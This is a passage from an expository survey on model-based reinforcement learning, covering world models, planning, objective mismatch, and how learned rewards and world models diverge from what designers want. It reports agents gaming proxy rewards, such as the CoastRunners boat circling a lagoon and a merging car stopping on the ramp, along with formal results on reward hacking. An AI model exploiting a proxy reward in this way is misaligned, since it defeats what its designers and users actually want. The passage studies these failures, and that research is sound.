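The computation needed to run these models is a serious obstacle. *Ep#101* of the RoboPapers podcast (Paxton, 2026) presents a method by Joseph Amigo and Rooholla Khorrambahkt that uses two models. A large one generates the imagined sequence, and a small one approximates how the outcome would change if the actions changed slightly. The policy can then learn from the small model's gradients without computing them through the large one.

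Language models can serve as world models for text-based tasks. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned two small language models to predict what happens after each action. The models were more than 99% accurate in a household environment and about 70% accurate in a text adventure. In the structured environments, plans made inside the model succeeded in the real environment more than 90% as often as plans made through direct interaction. On a simulated shopping site, this figure averaged around 70%, but it rose to nearly 100% when the researchers started the simulation from real observations.

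Many of these newer models predict what will happen without predicting reward. A video of a robot arm lifting a cup doesn't show whether anyone wanted the cup lifted. A robot can learn without reward by imitating demonstrations. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines a "world-action model" as a policy built on a pretrained video or world model that predicts how a scene will change and produces the matching actions. This definition doesn't include reward. To improve on its demonstrations by practising in such a model, a robot needs a score from another source, as Dreamer 4 needed the event log.

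## Whether skilled behaviour requires a learned model

Learned models helped MuZero and Dreamer become skilful, and some researchers expect any highly capable agent to need one. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, note that supporters of this view often point to people's ability to imagine the results of an action before taking it.

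One argument predicts that highly skilled agents will plan with learned models, because trial and error alone cannot find good behaviour in complex environments, where reward is rare and experience is hard to gather. With a model, an agent can evaluate actions it has never tried and work out new behaviour when the reward changes. But a model could be useful even if that prediction is wrong. It might help only during training, or an agent might develop a model that its designers never built.

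### Learning from little experience

The best evidence that learned models reduce the experience an agent needs comes from agents such as EfficientZero, which learned each Atari game from about two hours of play. But a poor model can increase the amount needed. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that before MuZero, agents that modelled Atari games pixel by pixel did worse than well-tuned model-free agents, even when both had little data.

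Agents can also gather experience quickly wherever a fast simulator exists. In 2019 OpenAI Five, a team of agents trained by policy gradients, beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in StarCraft II after first imitating human games. In 2022 DeepMind's DeepNash reached expert level at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. None of the three planned with a learned model, so their results show that skill at long, complicated games doesn't require a built-in model. But each played far more games than a person could in a lifetime, so the results don't show that an agent can do without one when data are scarce.

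Language models trained with policy gradients are another counterexample. However, they start reinforcement learning after training to predict enormous amounts of text, so they already succeed at many tasks some of the time and receive reward more often than an agent starting from scratch.

Learning a model might also help without planning, because predicting the environment could give a network better internal features for a model-free method to use. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea with an agent called MR.Q. An encoder turns each state and action into a list of numbers, and learns to predict the reward, the encoding of the next state and whether the episode ends. An ordinary value function and policy use the encoding. MR.Q does not plan with its predictions or practise on imagined sequences.

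There is a mathematical reason to expect this to work. Suppose the value of an action is a weighted sum of its features $z$. A model-based learner fits weights $w_r$ that predict the reward and a matrix $W_p$ that predicts the next features, then adds up predicted rewards over the whole future:

$$w = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t W_p^t\, w_r$$

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the usual model-free update, if it converges, reaches the same $w$. In this linear case, with the features fixed, using a model doesn't change the final answer, so its benefit would have to come from finding good features.

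MR.Q used the same settings in 118 environments. It outperformed DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on a suite of 28 simulated control tasks, whether it received joint positions or images. DreamerV3, which has 40 times as many parameters, did better on Atari. When the researchers trained MR.Q's encoder without the predictions, its average Atari score fell by 78 percentage points on the human-normalised scale. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that planning may be unnecessary on these benchmarks. They also say that MR.Q isn't equipped for tasks where exploration is hard. Those include the sparse-reward tasks that, according to the argument, require models.

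*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) reports a different pattern for agents that use a record of recent experience to adapt to a new task. In its ablation, agents that learned a model but did not plan with it performed about as well as model-free agents. Planning with the model improved performance considerably, though the gains levelled off at about ten search candidates. Better features therefore do not always explain the whole benefit of a model.

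### What search adds to MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues measured where MuZero's search affects performance. They switched off different combinations of its three uses: computing training targets, choosing actions during training and choosing actions after training. They tested the resulting agents on eight tasks, including Sokoban, a small version of Go, Atari games and simulated control. In the table, 0% is the performance of an untrained policy and 100% is that of the full MuZero.

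| Where the agent uses full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; one-step lookahead supplies the training targets | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both uses during training | 90.3% |
| Both uses during training, and choosing actions afterwards | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training. An agent trained with search kept about 90% of its full performance when it acted directly from its policy. But search at decision time mattered a great deal in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum. Training with search trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go.

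Searching more after training often failed to help. With 625 simulations per move, far more than the agents had used in training, the median score was 4.7 percentage points below the baseline. To test whether errors in the learned model caused this, Hamrick and colleagues replaced it with the real simulator, and the median score improved by only about two points.

The value function was another source of error. Hamrick and colleagues tried a breadth-first search, which expands every action at one depth before going deeper and doesn't use the policy to decide where to look. Performance fell sharply, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, evaluating each of the five possible moves once and choosing the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy. They suggest that the value estimates are least accurate for actions the policy rarely takes. This weakens the claim that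 a model lets an agent judge actions it has not tried, because even perfectly predicting the state an action leads to is of limited use if the agent misjudges that state's value.

These experiments tested agents mostly on the tasks they had trained for, so the policy had time to learn what search finds. Later work on reaching specified goals found larger benefits from search. *Rethinking Actions* (2026) compares carrying out a learned proposal for the next actions directly with using a world model to search for alternatives near that proposal. Search raised success from 58.4% to 97.6% on a block-pushing task, but only from 75.2% to 78.7% on RoboTwin, a robot benchmark. On the Cube task, the proposal alone succeeded 98.4% of the time, and search added 0.4 percentage points.

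The quality of the policy seems to explain much of this variation. In *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026), search helped most when the recorded behaviour used for training was poor. But search depended on a policy learned from that behaviour, and performance on difficult walking tasks dropped sharply without that policy. A learned procedure can also replace search. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) describes a planner that produces its plan directly, without comparing many candidates. It planned 1.9 to 16.5 times faster than a search-based planner.

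### Changing the goal

A planner has a clearer advantage when the task changes, because it can adjust without further training. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this requires the planner's model to be accurate.

DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, two world models for visual tasks, can each be used for many goals without further training. They learn to predict encoded images and are not trained on a reward. A user sets a goal by supplying an image of the desired outcome. The planner then uses the model to predict the result of many action sequences, and scores each by how close its predicted encoding is to the encoding of the goal image.

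Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, tested whether the planner's best-scored action sequences were the best by running its candidates in the simulator and comparing the scores with the results. On PointMaze, a navigation task, a small search by JEPA-WM found at least one successful sequence in 90.3% of episodes. The sequence with the best score succeeded in only 56.2%, while a randomly chosen candidate succeeded in 34.0%.

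The result changed with a much larger search, in which the best-scored candidate succeeded in 75.7% of episodes and a random one in 76.9%. The search had repeatedly used the score to discard worse sequences, so most of the remaining candidates were about equally good and the final choice hardly mattered. Carrying out a single plan from this search succeeded in 77.1% of episodes, and replanning after each action raised that to 91.0%. So the high success rate came partly from wide search and from correcting mistakes along the way.

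The source of the scoring errors varied by task. Zhang and Li replaced the predicted outcome of each candidate with the image it actually produced, keeping the same distance measure. They measured how much worse the best-scored candidate was than the best available one, on a scale where 0 is a perfect choice and 1 is no better than random. On PointMaze this figure fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of the error had come from the predictions. On a block-pushing task it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, because a small distance between encoded images was a poor guide to success.

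Adapting to a new environment is different from pursuing a new goal in a familiar one. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on a few mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game and tested it on new ones. Search helped only slightly with the learned model and more with the real simulator, but even then the agents scored well below those trained directly on the new mazes.

### Accurate models and useful models

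Developers usually train a world model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, then use it to find actions that earn a high return. Accurate prediction does not guarantee a high return. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys this problem. The name "objective mismatch" comes from work in 2020 which found that more accurate models often did not produce higher returns. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues) explains that a small error in a critical state can lead to bad actions, while a large error does no harm if the agent never visits the states where it occurs.

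Accuracy does give some protection. Suppose a model's rewards are wrong by at most $\varepsilon_r$, and the errors in its transition probabilities from any state and action add up to at most $\varepsilon_p$. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the error in its best action values is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_p\, r_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

A perfect model gives perfect values. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on the value error multiplies the reward error by 10 and the transition error by 45 times the maximum reward, so an agent with a nearly perfect model may still choose badly.

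Conversely, an inaccurate model can have the right values, as an example in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues, 2022) shows. The example has two states, here called A and B, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The table compares the real environment with a learned model.

| State and action | True reward | True chance of B next | Model's reward | Model's chance of B next | Best action value in both |
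|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | −0.45 | 30% | 0.02 | 0% | 0.16 |
| A, second | −0.10 | 1% | −1.64 | 100% | 0.06 |
| B, first | 0.50 | 80% | 0.19 | 100% | 1.89 |
| B, second | 0.50 | 1% | −1.04 | 100% | 0.66 |

In the real environment, the second action in state A gives a reward of −0.10 and nearly always leaves the agent in A, so its value is −0.10 + 0.9 × (0.99 × 0.16 + 0.01 × 1.89) = 0.06. The model predicts a reward of −1.64 and a certain move to B, which gives −1.64 + 0.9 × 1.89 = 0.06. Both predictions are badly wrong, but the errors cancel. A planner using this model would choose the first action in both states, which is the best policy in the real environment.

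A more accurate model can produce much worse behaviour. One such model is exactly right except that it predicts a reward of +0.05 for the second action in state A, when the true reward is −0.10. Solving this model gives the second action a value of 0.64 and the first 0.55, so the agent keeps choosing the second. In the real environment, that policy has a value of −0.81 from state A, compared with 0.16 for the best policy.

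Value equivalence is one answer to this problem. It treats two models as equivalent if they give the same result when the agent uses them to update its values. Grimm and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 for a chosen set of policies and value functions. Nikishin and colleagues use a narrower version that only considers the optimal values $Q^*$. A model with reward $\hat r$ and transitions $\hat p$ then needs to satisfy

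$$\hat r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big] = Q^*(s,a)$$

for every state and action. Both columns of predictions in the table do so, up to rounding. The researchers trained models to support good decisions directly, and some were less accurate than a random model yet still provided useful training targets for the value function. MuZero's hidden states follow a similar principle.

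This solution can make a model less useful for other tasks. Suppose the designer now rewards the agent only for getting from A to B. The first action takes about three attempts on average and the second about 100. The learned model predicts that the first action never reaches B and the second always does, so the planner would choose the second. Because the model was free to ignore details irrelevant to the original task, it lacks information that the new task needs. A model trained to predict observations, such as Dreamer's, keeps more of that information.

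Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and policy on one shared objective, which rewards both for producing imagined sequences that have high return and that a classifier cannot distinguish from real experience. Under certain conditions, this objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of the real expected return. However, the term that penalises the policy for unrealistic steps reduced performance on continuous control tasks where the agent could still explore.

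### Models that training produces inside a policy

An agent without a separate world model may still learn to look ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent, DRC, has a recurrent network that performs three rounds of computation before each move. Earlier work had found that agents of this type outperform MuZero at Sokoban and solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute.

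The researchers trained simple classifiers on the agent's internal activity, using 32 numbers for each square of the board. Some classifiers could predict whether the agent would later step onto a square, and from which direction. Others predicted where it would push each box. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate with each extra round of computation.

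To test whether the routes affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then changed its internal activity to mark the short route as one it would never use and the first square of the long route as its next destination. When they made this change at the final layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% when they added random changes of similar size. A similar intervention on the route of a box worked in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1%.

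These interventions are good evidence that the agent acts on an internal plan. The evidence that it evaluates alternatives is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which an apparent route changed after running into an obstacle. The network's layout matches the board's grid, which may make this kind of planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second network design and a second game, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

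In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each made up of a sequence of subgoals. They prove that if the agent does reasonably well at all goals with up to $n$ subgoals, someone who observes only its choices can reconstruct how the environment works.

The method is like offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose an attempt to cross a river succeeds with probability 0.7, and the agent must make ten attempts. For each $k$, the agent commits to either "at most $k$ successes" or "more than $k$", and its first action shows which it has chosen. The best agent picks "more than $k$" while $k$ is 6 or less, and "at most $k$" once $k$ reaches 7. From the switch at 7 out of 10, an observer can estimate the probability as 0.7. The observer can estimate every other transition probability in the same way by giving the agent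 different goals.

If the agent achieves each goal at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in an estimated probability $P$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.5$ and an agent half as reliable as the best possible one, this comes to 0.10 when $n=101$ and 0.01 when $n=10{,}001$. So even a fairly unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if it can handle very long sequences of subgoals.

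The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or act randomly. For agents that act randomly, the guarantee requires $\delta$ below one half, and the estimates are less precise.

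The theorem does not cover agents that optimise only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of even an optimal agent of this kind need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. The theorem also does not apply to an agent that is good at one task, such as winning at Dota 2, unless the agent can also pursue the many other goals used in the proof.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate environments, cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. That is correct if "world model" means information an observer could recover from the agent's behaviour. But the theorem doesn't imply that engineers must build a separate model, since model-free training could produce the same information inside a policy. Richens and colleagues also point out that their proof shows only that the model exists, not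 that the agent plans with it. The recovered model predicts states but not reward, because the agent receives each goal from outside.

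## How the reward an agent learns comes to differ from what was wanted

An agent that gets its goal from outside may get the wrong one, and even with the right goal it may misjudge the results of its actions. At least four separate mistakes can cause these failures, and any of them could affect a delivery robot.

The designers of a delivery robot might reward it for each parcel it delivers and forget to penalise broken ones. They might instead fit a reward model to people's choices between short video clips. People prefer clips in which the robot approaches a customer's door, so the fitted model might reward it for standing at doors. If the robot plans with a world model, that model might generate images of parcels unlike anything a camera has recorded, and the reward model would have no basis for scoring them. Or the reward might be right everywhere while the world model puts an icy stretch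 on the wrong road.

All of this can happen without the robot interfering with the device that delivers its reward. Such interference is a separate problem called reward tampering. In goal misgeneralisation, which is also a separate problem, the reward is correct but the trained agent pursues something else in new situations.

### A reward that leaves something out

The best-known case of an omission comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game gives points for hitting targets laid out along the route, and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Their agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the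 wrong way, but the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players.

The targets worked as a shaping reward, which is a reward for steps on the way to a goal. DeepMind (2020) points out that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns a number to every position on the course, such as its distance along the track, and rewards the agent for the change in that number. With no discounting, a boat that drives in a circle loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. The CoastRunners targets were not potential-based, because they rewarded the boat again on every lap of the lagoon.

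In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied such errors more systematically. They wrote nine faulty rewards, or proxies, for four simulated tasks: controlling cars on a highway, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies put the wrong weights on the right considerations. Others measured a concept differently, such as by using speed in place of commuting time, or measured it in only part of the system. They then trained agents of different capability, mainly by varying the size of the agents' networks.

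With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell sharply when the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little, but agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. If merging leaves all 21 cars travelling at 22 metres per second, the average is 22. If the merging car instead stops and never arrives, and the other 20 travel at 25, the average is 23.8.

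The other failures depend more on what the researchers chose as the true objective. In the insulin task, the proxy measured the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more, even after counting the savings from fewer hospital visits. A patient who can afford the insulin might prefer that result. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the more capable agents also earned more of the game's own points because they flew further.

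These were small networks, each trained for a single simulator, so the results can't be used to estimate how often current systems fail. They show that a proxy can look sound early in training and fail later. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated both in the first 1% of training and when the proxy reward was highest. The exception was the merging task with average speed as its proxy.

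### A reward that confuses means with ends

The makers of CoastRunners deliberately put targets along the route, but a reward model fitted to people's choices can come to reward intermediate steps without anyone intending it. For example, Alice may choose vegetables over ice cream because she likes how they taste, or because she wants to be healthy even though she dislikes the taste. If her reason is health but an assistant assumes she likes the taste, it will cook her more vegetables when a healthier ice cream would have suited her better.

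In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use this example and describe the mistake as confusing reward with value, which also counts what a state leads to. They show how much damage a slight confusion can do in a world with three states. The table adds specific numbers to their example. The last column gives the extra total reward an agent can expect if it starts in that state rather than in the waiting state and acts as well as possible.

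| State | True reward per step | What can happen next | Extra value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | "Move" reaches preparation one time in 100 | 0 |
| Preparation | −1 | "Move" reaches the goal, "stay" remains here | 18.6 |
| Goal | 20 | The agent returns to waiting | 19.8 |

The designer wants the highest average reward per step over the long run. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps waiting, one preparing and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 in those 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average.

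Now suppose the learned reward for preparation is 0.2, when the true reward is −1. Staying in preparation earns a learned reward of 0.2 per step, while a full round trip earns 20.2 in 102 steps, an average of 0.198. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays in preparation permanently. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest of any policy in this world. The learned reward is correct in the other two states, and its error of 1.2 is small compared with the goal's reward of 20.

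Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if, after rescaling and shifting, it is a mixture of the true reward $r$ and the best achievable value $V^*$:

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*, \qquad c>0,\quad 0<\beta\le 1$$

$\beta$ is the degree of conflation. In the example above, a mixture of 7% value and 93% reward is enough to keep the agent in preparation. They prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the best policy under the learned reward is the worst policy under the true one if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

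The standard way of learning from comparisons can produce far more than 7%. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to two clips of behaviour and assumes that people compare only the rewards within each clip. But people also consider what is likely to happen afterwards. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the value of the clip's last state:

$$P(h \succ h') = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V^*(s_T) - \sum_{t=0}^{T'-1} r(s'_t) - V^*(s'_{T'})\right)$$

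Here $h$ and $h'$ are the two clips. In a simple example, both begin in the waiting state and last one step, but the agent reaches preparation in one and is still waiting in the other. People who compared only the rewards of the states reached would choose preparation 27% of the time, because its reward is 1 lower. People who think ahead choose it almost every time, because its value is 18.6 higher. The learning method treats that preference as a difference in reward, so it assigns preparation a reward 18.6 higher than waiting. With unlimited comparisons of this kind, linking all the states, the learned reward equals $V^*$ plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

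Some evidence of this comes from outside toy examples. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues used human feedback to train an agent to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung and never went on to the key. It could stay there indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

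Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in environments where the agent can rarely revisit high-reward states and can easily remain in states with high value but poor reward. But their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they think a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The ladder fits the pattern, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises.

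One remedy is to fit the model of choice that includes the value term. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) explains that both the reward function and the value function can then be learned from the same choices. Another remedy is to interpret people's feedback as a judgment of the action. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best action available. Knox and colleagues, cited by Marklund and colleagues, note that using the advantage as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged. In the three-state world, the advantage of staying in preparation is about −1.2 and that of moving on is 0, so the agent moves on. In practice, agents trained on an approximate learned advantage performed poorly.

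Both remedies require a better account of how people choose, and no such account will be perfect. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate the account must be when a system infers reward from demonstrations. They proved that a demonstrator can differ very slightly from the assumed model and still cause a huge error in the inferred reward. But the proof uses an artificial demonstrator, whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions. Under a smoothness condition, the expected error in the reward's parameters is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. The condition roughly means that a person who comes to prefer an option as its reward rises does not switch away as the reward rises further. In experiments with simulated biases and with real people, small errors in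 the model did not produce large errors in the inferred reward.

That is encouraging for reward learning, but it concerns the distance between two reward functions, not the resulting agent's performance. Hong and colleagues note that some environments amplify small differences between reward functions, as the three-state world does.

### A reward predictor faced with impossible states

A planner also needs to know the reward in the states its world model generates. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, shows how a planner can get these rewards wrong in a simple game called Shooter. A spaceship fires bullets at three targets. Each shot reduces the reward by 1, a hit in the middle of a target adds 20 and any other hit adds 10. The shape of the explosion indicates which kind of hit it was.

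The world model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of pixels around the same position in the current image. When a bullet reaches a target, the coming explosion will cover some pixels whose patches don't include the bullet. The model therefore produces a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game.

The game's rules don't determine the reward for this image. Someone who knows the game would probably write a reward function that checks for the exact shape of each explosion and otherwise returns 0. That function would be correct in every real state. Suppose, though, that a bullet takes three steps to reach the middle of a target and the discount factor is 0.9. The shot is really worth −1 + 0.729 × 20 ≈ 13.6, but the planner predicts an explosion with the wrong shape, so the reward function returns 0 and the planner values the shot at −1. It therefore chooses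 not to fire. Another function could assign 1,000 to the malformed image and still be correct in every real state, and the planner would then choose actions that it predicts will produce that image.

Talvitie's solution is to fit the reward predictor to the world model's mistakes. Training runs the game and the model side by side with the same actions, and the predictor learns to map each imagined state to the reward that the real game gave at that step. It can then learn that this particular malformed explosion means 20 points. The method tries to reduce

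$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)\big|$$

where $s_t$ is the real state and $z_t$ the imagined one after the same actions. If the environment is deterministic and the actions in the imagined sequences do not depend on the current state, this sum is an upper limit on the average error in the planner's action values. It contains no separate term for errors in the imagined states. A wrong picture does no harm in this calculation if the predictor attaches the right reward to it.

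In the version of Shooter with this flaw, planning with the hand-written reward function failed even when the world model had been trained to keep its imagined sequences stable. A reward predictor trained only on real states did poorly. With one trained on imagined states, the agent performed about as well as it did when planning with a perfect model. The test used a single small game, but the issue also applies to larger systems. Like Talvitie's method, MuZero's training on Atari fits reward predictions along imagined steps. Dreamer fits its reward predictor to real experience, so it depends more on imagined states resembling real ones.

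### A world model that ranks policies wrongly

A planner can choose badly if its world model is wrong about what its actions do, even if its reward function is right in every state, real or imagined. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for each trip it starts, and takes either the high road or the low road each time. The high road is safe, but each trip on the low road has a 1% chance of wrecking the robot, after which it earns nothing more. The robot's world model assigns this risk to the high road and treats the low road as safe.

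Always taking the safe road gives a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$. On the dangerous road, the robot survives each trip with probability 0.99, so the return is $1/(1-0.99\gamma)$.

| Discount factor | Policy | Real return | Return in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | High road | 10 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | Low road | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | High road | 100 | 50.3 |
| 0.99 | Low road | 50.3 | 100 |

Each of the model's transition probabilities is within one percentage point of the true value, but the model ranks the two policies in the wrong order, so the robot takes the low road. This reduces its return by 8% with a discount factor of 0.9 and by half with a discount factor of 0.99.

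*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which uses an example of this form in a proof, turns the idea into a definition. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the transitions follow $T$. Two transition models $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

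This copies an earlier definition for rewards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, keep the environment fixed and compare two reward functions, such as a proxy and the true reward. The pair is hackable if some policy $\pi$ has a higher return than $\pi'$ under one function and a lower return under the other:

$$J_{R}(\pi) > J_{R}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{R'}(\pi') > J_{R'}(\pi)$$

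In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, meaning it can rank two choices of rooms in the opposite order from the owner. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 under the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 but is worth 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, no choice of rooms reverses the owner's ranking, so an incomplete reward can be harmless.

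### Why harmless errors are rare

That second proxy is harmless only if the robot always cleans the same rooms. If it can also choose at random, one possible policy is to clean only the attic, on half of all days, and another is to clean only the kitchen, every day. The first policy scores 0.5 under both the proxy and the owner's reward, while the second scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's reward. Allowing random choices therefore makes the two rewards a hackable pair, because switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward and lowers the owner's.

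Skalse and colleagues prove that this nearly always happens when the set of policies is large. The return of a policy is a weighted sum,

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. We can picture each policy as a point on a map, with these visit counts as its coordinates. Each reward function then has one direction in which return rises fastest. If that direction is north for one reward and north-east for the other, a short step to the west-north-west increases the first return and reduces the second. The policies at the two ends of the step form a reversed pair.

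The argument applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning some policy and every sufficiently small change to it. Hacking is possible on such a set unless the two reward functions rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that are nearly the best under the proxy doesn't change this result, because those policies also include an open region.

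The proof does not carry over directly to world models, because changing one transition probability affects every state that may follow, so return is not a weighted sum of the transition probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* instead holds each transition model fixed and considers how return changes with the policy. For finite numbers of states and actions, return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If the directions of steepest increase under the two models differ at any policy in the open region, a short step produces a reversed pair, as before. If the directions agree throughout the region, the two models must rank all policies identically, because such ratios are very regular functions. The same two exceptions therefore apply, and nearly every imperfect world model reverses the ranking of some pair of policies.

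Reward functions and world models differ when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set and any reward function $R$, another reward function ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair or treating them all as equal. Their proof gradually changes $R$ into $-R$, which reverses every ranking. Before any pair can reverse, its two returns must become equal. Stopping at the first such tie gives a reward function that makes some policies equal but reverses no pair. The 2026 paper found that the proof also needs a condition that rules out sets whose visit counts all lie on a single line.

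A transition model cannot be negated, because probabilities cannot fall below 0 and must add up to 1. The 2026 paper gives an example in which the guarantee fails, with two states that each have one action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0. The first policy always takes the rewarded action, the second never does, and the third takes it in only one of the states. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first policy has a return of 10 and the second a return of 0, wherever the actions lead. The third policy's return is somewhere between. Every possible transition model gives this same ranking, so no model can rank the policies differently without reversing a pair.

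No error in the world model can mislead a planner choosing among these three policies, so this example is safe. But there is no general guarantee that different but harmless world models exist. Such a guarantee does exist for rewards, though it doesn't ensure that a designer's particular proxy is harmless. For example, the cleaning robot has only eight fixed choices of rooms, yet the proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable.

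### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Since some reversals are nearly inevitable, a more useful question is how large they can be. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they disagree about a pair of policies and both differences in return are greater than $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, measured as the most by which it can misjudge the chance of any set of next states. No such disagreement can occur if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

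$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, this safe horizon is $(2+\sqrt{400})/2 = 11$ steps. The delivery robot's model has exactly this error. With a discount factor of 0.9, its horizon is 10, within the limit, and the two differences in the table are about 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is 100, and the differences are almost 50. At a horizon of exactly 11 they would be 1, so the same guarantee cannot hold for any longer horizon.

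The guarantee still allows the agent to lose more than $\varepsilon$. If the model scores the worse policy higher by less than $\varepsilon$, the pair doesn't count as a violation, however large the real difference. But the proof does limit the real loss to $2\varepsilon$.

To use the result, a designer has to know the model's largest error over all states and actions, including those the agent has never tried. That is difficult for a world model learned from video. The limit can also be much larger than the actual reversals. In one three-state example in the paper, with a discount factor of 0.9, the limit was 8.8 and the largest actual reversal was 0.66.

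### Whether a reversed ranking matters

The theorems for large policy sets prove only that a reversed pair exists. The pair might consist of two policies that no training run would produce, or two whose returns differ by a millionth of a point. The theorems therefore don't show that an agent will move from the better policy to the worse one, or that it would lose much by doing so.

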